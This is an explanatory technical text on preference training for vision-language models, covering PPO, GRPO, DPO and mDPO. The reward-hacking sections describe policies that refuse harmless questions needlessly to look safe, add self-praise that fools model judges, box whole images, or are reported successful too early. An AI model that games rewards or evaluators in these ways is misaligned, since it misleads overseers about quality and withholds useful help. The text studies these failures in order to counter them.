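PPO therefore needs four models: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value model. In LLaVA-RLHF, the value model started as a copy of the reward model, so even the 7-billion-parameter policy was trained with 13-billion-parameter reward and value models. Sun and colleagues fitted everything onto one graphics processor by training small added matrices instead of all the weights.

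The value model is also hard to train because it has to predict accurately at every token, while the reward model usually scores only the last one (*DeepSeekMath*, 2024).

### How GRPO does without a value model

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt instead. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

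$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the motorcycle question and they get rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1. The squared distances from it are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71. The advantages are then about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, while the two middle answers have no effect.

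GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a long, otherwise excellent description mentions a bowl that isn't in the image, GRPO makes that error more likely along with the rest. PPO's value model can in principle help give the error a lower advantage than the rest, if its predictions are good enough.

Subtracting the average suits learned reward models, whose scores are only comparable between answers to the same question. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier because it discards the size of the differences. Rewards of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 give the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0, so a difference that is only noise in the reward model can change the policy as much as a real one. If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty affects the policy.

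PPO subtracts this penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO keeps it out of the advantages by adding it to the loss.

GRPO training takes much less memory because it has no value model, but it needs more answers per prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often sample far more than with PPO, since each answer is judged only against the others. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. The multimodal experiments below used five or eight, probably because every answer also has to be scored.

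### LLaVA-RLHF and its first reward model

Sun and colleagues used PPO to train LLaVA-RLHF. Their first reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, probably because it was built from their fine-tuned model and so was likely to misread the same pictures as that model.

Sun and colleagues responded with Factually Augmented RLHF, which gives the reward model information that the policy doesn't have. For ordinary questions, this was five human-written captions of the picture. For multiple-choice questions that require outside knowledge, it was the written explanations that came with the dataset. If the captions describe a parked motorcycle and mention no people, the reward model can mark down an answer about a rider even if it doesn't see the picture clearly. The reward model received this text both during its training and when it scored the policy's answers. The method needed no new human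 comparisons, but it depended on captions and explanations that people had already written for other purposes.

They also added fixed terms to the reward. A correct choice on a yes/no or multiple-choice question earned 2 points and a wrong one earned 0. An unfinished answer lost 8 points. The length term depended on the kind of question, so a 200-token answer lost about 2.2 points on a general question and about 8.9 on a request for a detailed description, but gained about 0.6 on a reasoning question.

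Sun and colleagues trained the policy on 50,000 questions from LLaVA's conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. They used only the first question of each conversation, because later turns could repeat hallucinations from GPT-4's earlier answers. Training took about 500 steps of 512 answers each, so a reward model trained on 10,000 human choices scored roughly 250,000 answers.

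They trained the 7-billion-parameter policy in several ways to see what mattered. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general ability. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 compares the model's answers with its own. The last column gives GPT-4's average rating, from 0 to 6, of the model's answers to the 96 questions written to provoke hallucination.

| Training after fine-tuning | Reward model | MMBench | LLaVA-Bench | Hallucination questions |
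|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.1 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary PPO | 7 billion parameters | 50.8 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary PPO | 13 billion parameters | 48.9 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| With captions, explanations and known answers | 13 billion parameters | 51.4 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

With the larger reward model, GPT-4 rated the policy's conversation much higher, but the hallucination rating did not change. Sun and colleagues explain that the policy had learned to get higher rewards by giving longer answers. The full method raised the hallucination rating by only 0.3 points on 96 questions. They did not test the captions and the fixed terms separately, so either could be responsible.

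The improvement also disappears if we count hallucinations instead of averaging ratings. With the full method, the share of answers containing a hallucination stayed at about two thirds for the smaller model and went from 55 to 57 percent for the larger one. These changes amount to one or two questions. The ratings rose because GPT-4 also gave credit for informative answers. On questions about absent objects, such as the missing rider, the larger model's rating rose from 1.75 to 2.67, but the smaller one's fell from 2.08 to 1.83. This category has only 12 questions.

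On LLaVA-Bench, the biggest gain was in reasoning, where the smaller model's score rose from 95.0 to 109.5. Reasoning questions were also the only kind for which the reward favoured longer answers, and GPT-4 may have favoured them too. LLaVA-RLHF is now mainly of historical interest because its models were small and far weaker than current ones. Its main difficulty remains, which is that the reward model's vision is too weak to judge the policy.

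### Exploiting a reward on safety questions

Reward hacking is hard to study with a learned reward model because nobody knows the reward model's mistakes in advance. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead wrote reward formulas with known faults. They trained Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on questions about images, where the model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones.

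Each model was first fine-tuned on 2,439 examples, then trained with GRPO on 649 prompts, with eight answers to each. The test set had 320 questions, of which 239 were harmless.

The first reward was based only on the form of the response. A program classed a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I cannot". On a risky question, a refusal earned 3 points and anything else lost 3. On a harmless question, an answer earned 1.5 points and a refusal lost 1.5. A policy that can always tell the two kinds of question apart should answer every harmless one, but a policy that is unsure does best to refuse whenever it thinks the chance of risk is above one in three, because the stakes are twice as high on risky questions.

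This reward's formula also favours short answers, whether or not they are useful, because it subtracts 0.01 points per word and doesn't check what an answer says. A six-word reply to a harmless question scores 1.54 points even if it says nothing useful, while a useful 100-word reply scores 0.60.

The second reward gave up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer, and put less weight on whether the model refused. A refusal or an empty reply shares few words with a good answer to a harmless question, so the change made both less rewarding.

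A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results with the image, the reference answer and the risk label in front of it. It labelled an answer as hacking if the answer was generic, refused without need or aimed to look safe instead of being correct. Yao and colleagues report the share of answers with this label:

| Model size | Reward for form | Reward that checks reference answers | The same, plus a keyword check against the image |
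|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models had lower rates with every reward, but their size didn't make up for a bad reward. The judge also scored each answer from 0 to 10 against the fine-tuned model's answer to the same question. After training on the reward for form, 54.9 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers scored lower than before. With reference answers, 26.4 percent scored lower, and the average score rose slightly. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose by 0.01 points with the second reward, even though 41.7 percent of its answers got worse.

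When Yao and colleagues added borderline questions to the data, the smallest model's hacking rate with the reward for form rose from 42.6 to 48.1 percent. That reward gave 2 points for refusing a borderline question and 0.5 for answering it, so refusing scored higher whatever the picture showed. Some of the rise may reflect a harder test, since the test set also gained borderline questions.

To test whether training had created these failures or the models already had them, Yao and colleagues defined the newly rewarded failure rate as the hacking rate among only the questions where the training reward is higher for the new answer than for the fine-tuned model's answer. For example, if the judge labels 40 of 100 answers as hacking, the overall rate is 40 percent. If the reward went up on 50 of those questions and 25 of their new answers are hacking, the newly rewarded failure rate is 50 percent,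 which would mean that gains in reward fall disproportionately on bad answers.

This happened with both rewards, for the smallest and the largest model. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. Their measure doesn't quite establish that, because it leaves out whether the fine-tuned model's answer was also hacking the reward. A shorter refusal that replaces an old one and gets a higher reward still counts as newly rewarded. The direct comparison of scores before and after training is better evidence that the reward for form did harm.

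They also compared algorithms under an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and took away a point for most other answers. GRPO's hacking rate was 48 to 53 percent across model sizes. RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, had a rate of 67 to 68 percent. GRPO's division magnifies small differences in reward but shrinks extreme ones. If one answer in eight is the refusal sentence and the rest lose a point, that sentence gets an advantage of 6 under RLOO and about 2.6 under GRPO. A third algorithm, DAPO, had a high rate at 2 billion parameters (67.2 percent) but the lowest rate of any at 8 billion (45.5 percent), so the ranking depends on the model.

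### Whether unreliable visual checks make hacking worse

The last column of the table shows results after Yao and colleagues added a check against the image. Another model had listed about 19 objects, people and actions for each picture. The reward added points for mentioning them and deducted points for content words found neither in this list nor in the reference answer. The hacking rate was higher with the check at every model size. A policy can earn these points by naming "motorcycle" and "road" without saying anything useful, so it is plausible that the check made hacking worse.

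The differences are small, however, at 2.2 to 3.4 points, or 7 to 11 questions out of 320. Any one of them could be due to chance. All four go in the same direction, which makes chance less likely, but the models answered the same questions, so the results aren't independent. With borderline questions included, the gap for the smallest model was larger, at 6.1 points.

Yao and colleagues then make a stronger claim, that the reliability of the checker decides whether visual evidence helps. They tested this on chart questions, with Qwen3-VL-235B judging during training whether each answer was grounded in the image. The hacking rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. They describe the checker as the only change, but the task also changed, because the keyword check ran on safety questions and the model judge ran on chart questions. Charts may be easier to check, or visual evidence may help more with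 answering a chart question than with deciding whether to refuse. Separating the effect of the checker from that of the task would require running both checkers on the same questions.

Another problem with the chart result is that the model that judged answers during training also determined the final hacking rate. A policy trained with rewards from Qwen3-VL-235B should score better when Qwen3-VL-235B grades it, even if its answers are no better grounded. The experiment gives some reason to avoid keyword checks on safety questions, but it doesn't show that using a model judge instead would stop the hacking.

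The judging also limits how far the main results can be trusted. The judge wasn't blind, because the prompt identified the trained model's answer and always put it second. The judge also had reference answers written by another Qwen model, and the second reward trained the policy to use the words of such answers. Part of that reward's advantage may therefore come from the answers' resemblance to the references. But bias towards the trained model could not explain why most answers got worse under the reward for form, so that finding is fairly reliable.

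These rewards used no human preferences, so the percentages don't measure how often a learned reward model leads to hacking. The same mechanism still applies to learned rewards, because GRPO uses only the scores and makes higher-scoring answers more likely, whether the scores come from a formula or a neural network. If a learned reward model can't distinguish a correct description from an invented one, nothing in training favours the correct one. Learned rewards can also have the same asymmetry. If annotators penalise a harmful answer more heavily than a needless refusal, and the reward model reproduces this, an uncertain policy should refuse more often. A learned model's faults are harder to find because there is no explicit formula to inspect.

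### Self-praise and other ways to fool a learned reward

The clearest multimodal example with a learned reward comes from Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Generative RLHF-V*. They trained a generative judge by reinforcement learning on preference data, including 30,000 preferences about helpfulness. The judge writes its own criteria, analyses two answers and scores each. To train a policy with GRPO, they sampled five answers to each question, had the judge compare every pair, and used each answer's average score as its reward.

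With normal training, the generative judge beat a scalar reward model in most of the tests. A learned reward can raise some scores and lower others. For example, GRPO with the scalar model raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL's score on a safety benchmark from 32.0 to 83.1, but lowered its score on MM-Vet, a test of combined visual skills, from 60.3 to 56.9. With the generative judge, the MM-Vet score rose to 63.9.

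Zhou and colleagues then deliberately overtrained both the judge and the policy, making five passes over the data instead of two. The policy began to add long passages praising its own answers.

| Training of Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-Bench | LLaVA-Wilder | MIA-Bench | MM-Vet | MM-Vet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 61.8 | 52.6 | 60.3 | 53.0 |
| Two passes | 103.6 | 72.0 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
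| Five passes | 113.3 | 73.7 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 50.9 |

The self-praising policy scored highest on the first two benchmarks, where a model compares the answer with a reference answer. It did worse than the normally trained policy on the other three, and worse than the untrained model on the last two. GPT-4o, acting as judge, often repeated the praise in its assessment. When Zhou and colleagues removed the praise and had the answers judged again, the policy scored below the normally trained one.

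Self-praise therefore misled a judge that was not used in training. A developer who checked progress only with GPT-4o comparisons would have seen steady improvement and continued training. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the overtrained judge had become worse at reading text in images and relied more on what the answer claimed. Because they overtrained the judge and the policy together, the experiment can't show whether a policy trained for five passes would also have exploited a well-trained judge.

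They also say that hacking does not explain their main results, because the normally trained policy improved on all five benchmarks and its answers contained no self-praise. This rules out self-praise as the explanation but not subtler forms of hacking, since models grade the other benchmarks too.

A vision-language model used as a reward without special training can also fail. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used one to judge whether a simulated robot had completed a task called Assemble-Nut. The model often reported success too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

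Length remains the most familiar weakness of reward models. *AutoRule* (2025) cites work on text-only models in which PPO with a reward for length alone performed about as well as PPO with a learned reward model. If so, part of a reward model's contribution may be little more than a preference for longer answers. This is consistent with the longer answers that Sun and colleagues saw.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) collects further examples from vision-language models. Some policies guess from the wording of the question and invent visual evidence to match. Others reach the right answer through steps that contradict each other. When asked to draw a box around an object, a policy may box the whole picture to earn reward for overlap. Some of these cases involve rule-based rewards instead of learned ones. Developers of rule-based rewards have their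 own countermeasures, such as Vision-R1's gradually stricter overlap thresholds.

### How far training can go

The best-known measurement of the problem comes from text-only models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed to know the true quality of a very large number of answers. Human judges would have cost too much, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which were used to train smaller reward models, and a policy was then trained against the smaller models.

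The true reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL coefficient. Quality peaks where the derivative $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$ is zero, at $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so a policy could move further before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger policy started at a higher quality but peaked at nearly the same distance.

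Nearly everyone uses a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting policy to limit this exploitation. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early, because it did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting policy. They warn that this result could depend on their settings.

The multimodal experiments also show that a KL penalty is not enough to stop policies from exploiting the reward. Sun and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.1, Yao and colleagues to 0.04 and Zhou and colleagues to 0.02, and all three saw exploitation. These values are not directly comparable, because GRPO rescales the rewards and PPO, as described above, does not. The coefficient also does not limit the KL divergence, because a large enough gain in reward will outweigh the penalty.

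Where the limit should be depends on how many human comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on the average improvement in true reward:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The first limit holds because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't favour good answers very strongly. The second holds because the comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ answers, so on average the policy can't do better than the best relevant one among them.

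The second limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 10,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 4.45 times $\sigma$, and 100,000 allow 4.94, which is 11 percent more. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant, the limit is lower, but the same tenfold increase in comparisons raises it by about 20 percent. Beyond a divergence of roughly $\log(pM)$, further training gains little and mostly exploits errors.

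Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth on text, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the prediction fitted well. For images, nobody knows how many comparisons bear on a given prompt, so developers can't yet use the formula to decide when to stop. The theorem also assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of their rewards, so it doesn't directly cover labels collected during training.

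Early stopping needs a signal other than the reward, since the reward keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. A small set of human judgements would work, but new ones have to be collected for every checkpoint. An independent model judge is cheaper, though the self-praise result shows that two judges can share a weakness. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe signals from inside the networks, such as outliers in the reward model's representation of answers or an unusual change in the policy's final layer. These signals need no labels, but they come from work on language models and may miss a policy that misreads a picture.

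### Fresh labels and several reward models

Developers of text models collect fresh labels in rounds, which also counters reward hacking because annotators see each new exploit and can mark it down. But this means developers must keep paying for labels instead of buying them once. According to *SALMON* (2023), Anthropic's researchers found in 2022 that both the reward model and the policy needed weekly updates.

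*DeepSeekMath* describes a cheaper version for mathematics, where programs can check the answers. The reward model trains on the policy's new answers together with 10 percent of older data, which keeps it from forgetting earlier mistakes. The current policy then becomes the new reference model. Replacing the reference model allows further progress, but the KL penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

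If the new labels come from the policy or a related model, the reward model can come to share the policy's errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that the policy and evaluator may learn the same shortcuts, and they cite work in which purely self-generated rewards failed to produce a reliable evaluator. They conclude that some human preference data is still necessary. In the motorcycle example, a policy and a reward model that both mistakenly detect a rider would never generate the label that corrects them.

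Another option is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree, for instance by using the lowest score. An answer that exploits a flaw in one model then gains little. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such methods reduced the damage for text, but Yao and colleagues cite a study of image generation in which combining rewards helped only partly. The method depends on the models making different mistakes, and reward models that share an image encoder and preference pairs will often miss the same detail. Each model also adds to the memory and computation needed for training.

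Developers can drop the learned reward model when a program can check the answer. DeepSeek did this when training its R1 model on mathematics, and *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports that the aim was to avoid reward hacking. DeepSeek's researchers did not settle how to handle tasks without a reliable checker, which include most requests to describe a picture.

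## Direct preference optimisation when the prompt contains an image

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also drops the learned reward model, but it doesn't need a program that can check answers. It trains the policy on preference pairs with an ordinary loss, as in fine-tuning, and uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it for text-only models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The mathematics is the same for vision-language models, where the prompt $x$ includes the image. But in practice, a model can learn which answer people prefer without using the image.

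### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same objective as PPO and GRPO, the average reward minus the KL penalty. For one prompt $x$, this is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

PPO approaches the best policy by sampling answers and adjusting, but we can also write that policy down. Take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

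$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why no policy does better, solve this equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this expression into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

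In the motorcycle example, the reward model gave 1.2 to the answer that nobody is riding and 0.4 to the answer that the rider is a woman. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first answer against the second by $e^8$, or about 3,000. If the reference model is 30 times as likely to give the wrong answer as the right one, the best policy is about 100 times as likely to give the right answer as the wrong one.

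We can't use the formula for $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ answers that are 20 tokens long. But the pairwise loss for reward models needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it drops out. Substituting the expression for the reward into that loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

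$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The quantity $\hat r(x,y)$ is the answer's implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can.

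Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

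Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The weight is 0.50 at the start and 0.38 in this case. If the log-ratios were swapped, it would be 0.62, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly have more influence. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, training could make the model degenerate.

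### What DPO saves and what it still needs

DPO uses two models during training, the policy and the frozen reference model. At 7 billion parameters each, their weights take up 28 gigabytes, half as much as those of the four models in PPO. Since the pairs don't change, a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance and then unload that model. The policy doesn't write any answers during training, so there are none to score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as the main benefits. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on text models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation.

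DPO doesn't save money on labels, because it needs the same preference pairs as a reward model. Sun and colleagues' 10,000 comparisons would have cost $3,000 with either method. DPO also gets less use out of them. The reward model in LLaVA-RLHF scored roughly 250,000 new answers, while DPO would have trained only on the 20,000 answers in the comparisons.

Those answers can also be a poor match for the policy. In the original recipe, the reference model writes both answers and people label them, but developers often reuse public pairs that other models wrote. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

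Even well-matched pairs become outdated as training changes the policy. Suppose the policy stops claiming that the rider is a woman and starts to reply that the rider's face is hidden. No pair contains this new mistake, so the data does not penalise it directly. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) cites studies of text models in which pairs sampled from the current policy gave better results than a fixed set. However, new pairs need new labels, and sampling them gives up some of the savings that make DPO attractive.

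### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards. In the case above, the log-ratios were +2 and −3. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47, but the chosen answer is then about 14 percent as likely as it was before training. The probability that both answers lost must have gone to other answers that nobody has judged.

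Wang, Zhou and colleagues often saw the probability of the preferred answer fall when they trained vision-language models with DPO. One likely reason is that the preferred and rejected answers share much of their wording. "The motorcycle is parked and nobody is riding it" and "The motorcycle is parked and a woman is riding it" differ in only a few words, so an update that makes the second sentence less likely can easily make the first less likely too. The margin between them still grows as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

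A fall in the chosen answer's probability isn't always harmful, since the policy may be moving towards an answer better than both the chosen and rejected ones. But chosen answers are usually good, and a developer who monitors only the loss won't notice that the policy has become less likely to give them.

### Learning the preference without the picture

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether DPO uses images. They trained one version of Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, a dataset of 80,000 pairs labelled by a stronger model. They trained another version on the same 10,000 pairs with the images removed. On the 96 questions that Sun and colleagues wrote to provoke hallucination, the version trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

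This is possible because the loss doesn't require the policy to use the picture. If chosen answers tend to be more cautious, better organised or longer, the policy can lower the loss by making such answers more likely for every image. The trained policy may then rely on the question even more than before. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that Bunny often accepted false premises after DPO. LLaVA did the same when it described the rider of a parked motorcycle.

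The experiment is striking but limited, because DPO with images had raised Bunny's average rating only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, leaving little improvement that could have depended on the images. Wang, Zhou and colleagues blame the DPO objective more than the data, but the data may have made the shortcut easy. The answers in Silkie came from 12 models, and a policy could learn to prefer the style of the stronger ones. Pairs in which an annotator changed only the words that contradict the picture, as in RLHF-V, contain fewer stylistic clues. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test on pairs like those.

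Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs from the same source and found that DPO did not improve steadily as the number grew.

### Pairs that differ only in the image

Their remedy, mDPO, adds a second kind of pair. The question and the answer stay the same, but there are two images: the original and a randomly cropped version that no longer shows enough to support the answer. If $x$ is the prompt with the original image and $x_{\text{crop}}$ is the prompt with the cropped one, the additional loss is

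$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x_{\text{crop}},y_w)\big)$$

If the policy makes an answer more likely because of its style, both implicit rewards rise by the same amount and the loss stays at 0.69. The policy can lower the loss only by making the answer depend more on what the image shows.

When the second image was a crop, 27.0 percent of the trained model's descriptions mentioned an absent object, compared with 40.7 percent when it was an unrelated random image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that random images are too easy to tell apart from the original.

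mDPO also adds an anchor, a third loss that discourages the chosen answer from becoming less likely:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\delta\big)$$

With $\delta$ at its default of zero and $\beta$ at 0.1, the anchor loss is 0.60 for a log-ratio of +2 and 0.80 for a log-ratio of −2, whereas ordinary DPO treated these two cases as equal. The full mDPO loss is the sum of all three terms.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained Bunny with different combinations of these losses. The first two columns of results are for Sun and colleagues' 96 questions, and the last column gives the share of image descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

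| Training of Bunny | Average rating (0 to 6) | Answers with a hallucination | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and the anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and the image pairs | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

They conclude that the image pairs matter most and that the anchor alone helps only slightly. But the anchor matters much more when combined with the image pairs. Removing it from the full method lowers the rating by 0.46 points, while removing the image pairs lowers it by 0.60. This makes sense because the loss on image pairs also depends only on a margin, so the policy can reduce that loss by making the answer less likely with both images, as long as the answer's probability falls further with the crop.

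The largest gain was on the 12 questions with a false premise. Bunny's average rating on these was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Twelve questions are very few, but the difference is large, and ignoring the picture should harm answers to this kind of question most. On questions about attributes such as colour, the rating fell from 3.92 to 3.08.

Bunny also became less thorough. On AMBER, a benchmark with detailed labels for the objects in each picture, the share of Bunny's answers containing a hallucination fell from 64.9 to 37.7 percent, but the share of real objects it mentioned also fell, from 75.6 to 67.4 percent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from mentioning fewer objects. That doesn't explain the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where mDPO reduced the share of answers containing a hallucination from 34.7 to 24.5 percent and coverage of real objects rose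 slightly.

On the 96 questions, however, mDPO helped LLaVA much less than it helped Bunny. The share of LLaVA's answers with a hallucination was 57 percent before training, 65 percent after DPO and 54 percent after mDPO. For this model, the main benefit of mDPO was avoiding the increase in hallucinations that DPO had caused.

### Using similar photographs instead of crops

Cropped photographs don't resemble the images that usually confuse a model. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RE-ALIGN*, use real photographs instead, and build the rejected answer and the rejected image together:

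1. A strong vision-language model writes an answer about the original picture, which becomes the chosen answer.
2. GPT-4o mini blanks out words for objects, attributes and relationships.
3. A search over the training images finds those most similar to the original, using vectors from CLIP.
4. A model fills in the blanks while looking at the most similar image.
5. If the result differs enough from the chosen answer, it becomes the rejected answer. If not, the process moves on to the next most similar image.

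For the motorcycle, the text with blanks might be "The motorcycle is ___ and ___ is riding it." A model looking at a photograph of a similar street with a moving motorcycle could fill in "moving" and "a woman", a plausible mistake about the original picture. The last step also guards against a bad label. If the similar photograph showed another parked motorcycle, the chosen answer would be true of both images, and neither answer should count as worse.

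The loss is the sum of two terms, with no anchor. One is ordinary DPO on the two answers, and the other is an image loss like that of mDPO, but with the retrieved photograph instead of the crop. Xing and colleagues built pairs from 11,000 images and compared this loss with ordinary DPO on the same data. The last two columns show accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions.

| Model and training | ScienceQA | MM-Vet | POPE, random objects | POPE, objects that often appear together |
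|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.0 | 31.6 | 88.1 | 85.1 |
| – with DPO | 66.3 | 30.9 | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| – with DPO and image pairs | 68.1 | 32.1 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 47.6 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| – with DPO | 76.1 | 46.8 | 88.9 | 86.5 |
| – with DPO and image pairs | 76.5 | 48.3 | 90.6 | 87.0 |

Ordinary DPO had almost no effect, even though Xing and colleagues had designed the rejected answers to contain realistic visual mistakes. This supports Wang, Zhou and colleagues' view that better answer pairs aren't enough. Adding the image pairs improved scores in nearly every test, but usually by less than two points. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it made no difference on the harder of the two POPE tests.

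Xing and colleagues argue that a retrieved photograph gives a stronger signal than a crop, but they don't test this directly, and the two methods' published results come from different benchmarks. Re-Align takes more work to prepare because it needs a strong model to write and mask every answer, while cropping an image takes almost none. Neither method needs new human labels for its image pairs.

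### Giving clear preferences more weight

Image pairs change what DPO learns from, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed how much each pair counts when they trained models on the 120,000 human-labelled pairs in MM-RLHF. They used every pair of answers with different ranks, while many methods use only some of the possible pairs from a ranking. Ordinary DPO treats all these pairs equally, even though the difference between the best and worst of four answers is usually obvious and the difference between the third and fourth may be one small error.

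Their method, MM-DPO, scores both answers with MM-RLHF-Reward, the reward model that writes a critique first. If the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected answer's by $\delta$, the pair gets its own value of $\beta$:

$$\beta(\delta)=\beta_{\text{ori}}\big(1+w\,(1-e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

Here $\beta_{\text{ori}}$ is the usual value of 0.1, $w$ limits how far $\beta$ can rise above it, and $k$ sets how quickly $\beta$ approaches that limit. With $w$ and $k$ both at their default of 0.5, $\beta$ stays at 0.100 for a score difference of 0, rises to 0.120 for a difference of 1 and 0.143 for a difference of 4, and can never exceed 0.150.

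At the start of training, a pair's influence is proportional to $\beta$, so the clearest pairs count up to 50 percent more than the closest ones. This advantage shrinks later because a higher $\beta$ also widens the margin and lowers the loss sooner. Once the two log-ratios differ by more than about 10, a pair with $\beta = 0.15$ has less influence than one with $\beta = 0.10$. This fits the derivation, where a higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

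MM-DPO therefore brings back a reward model, but only to score a fixed set of answers, so a developer can run it once before training and then unload it. Its scores also can't override the annotators' preferences, because Zhang and colleagues don't let $\beta$ fall below its usual value. But the method gives the most weight to pairs whose scores differ most, so if an annotator notices a small hallucination that the reward model misses, the pair will get little extra weight.

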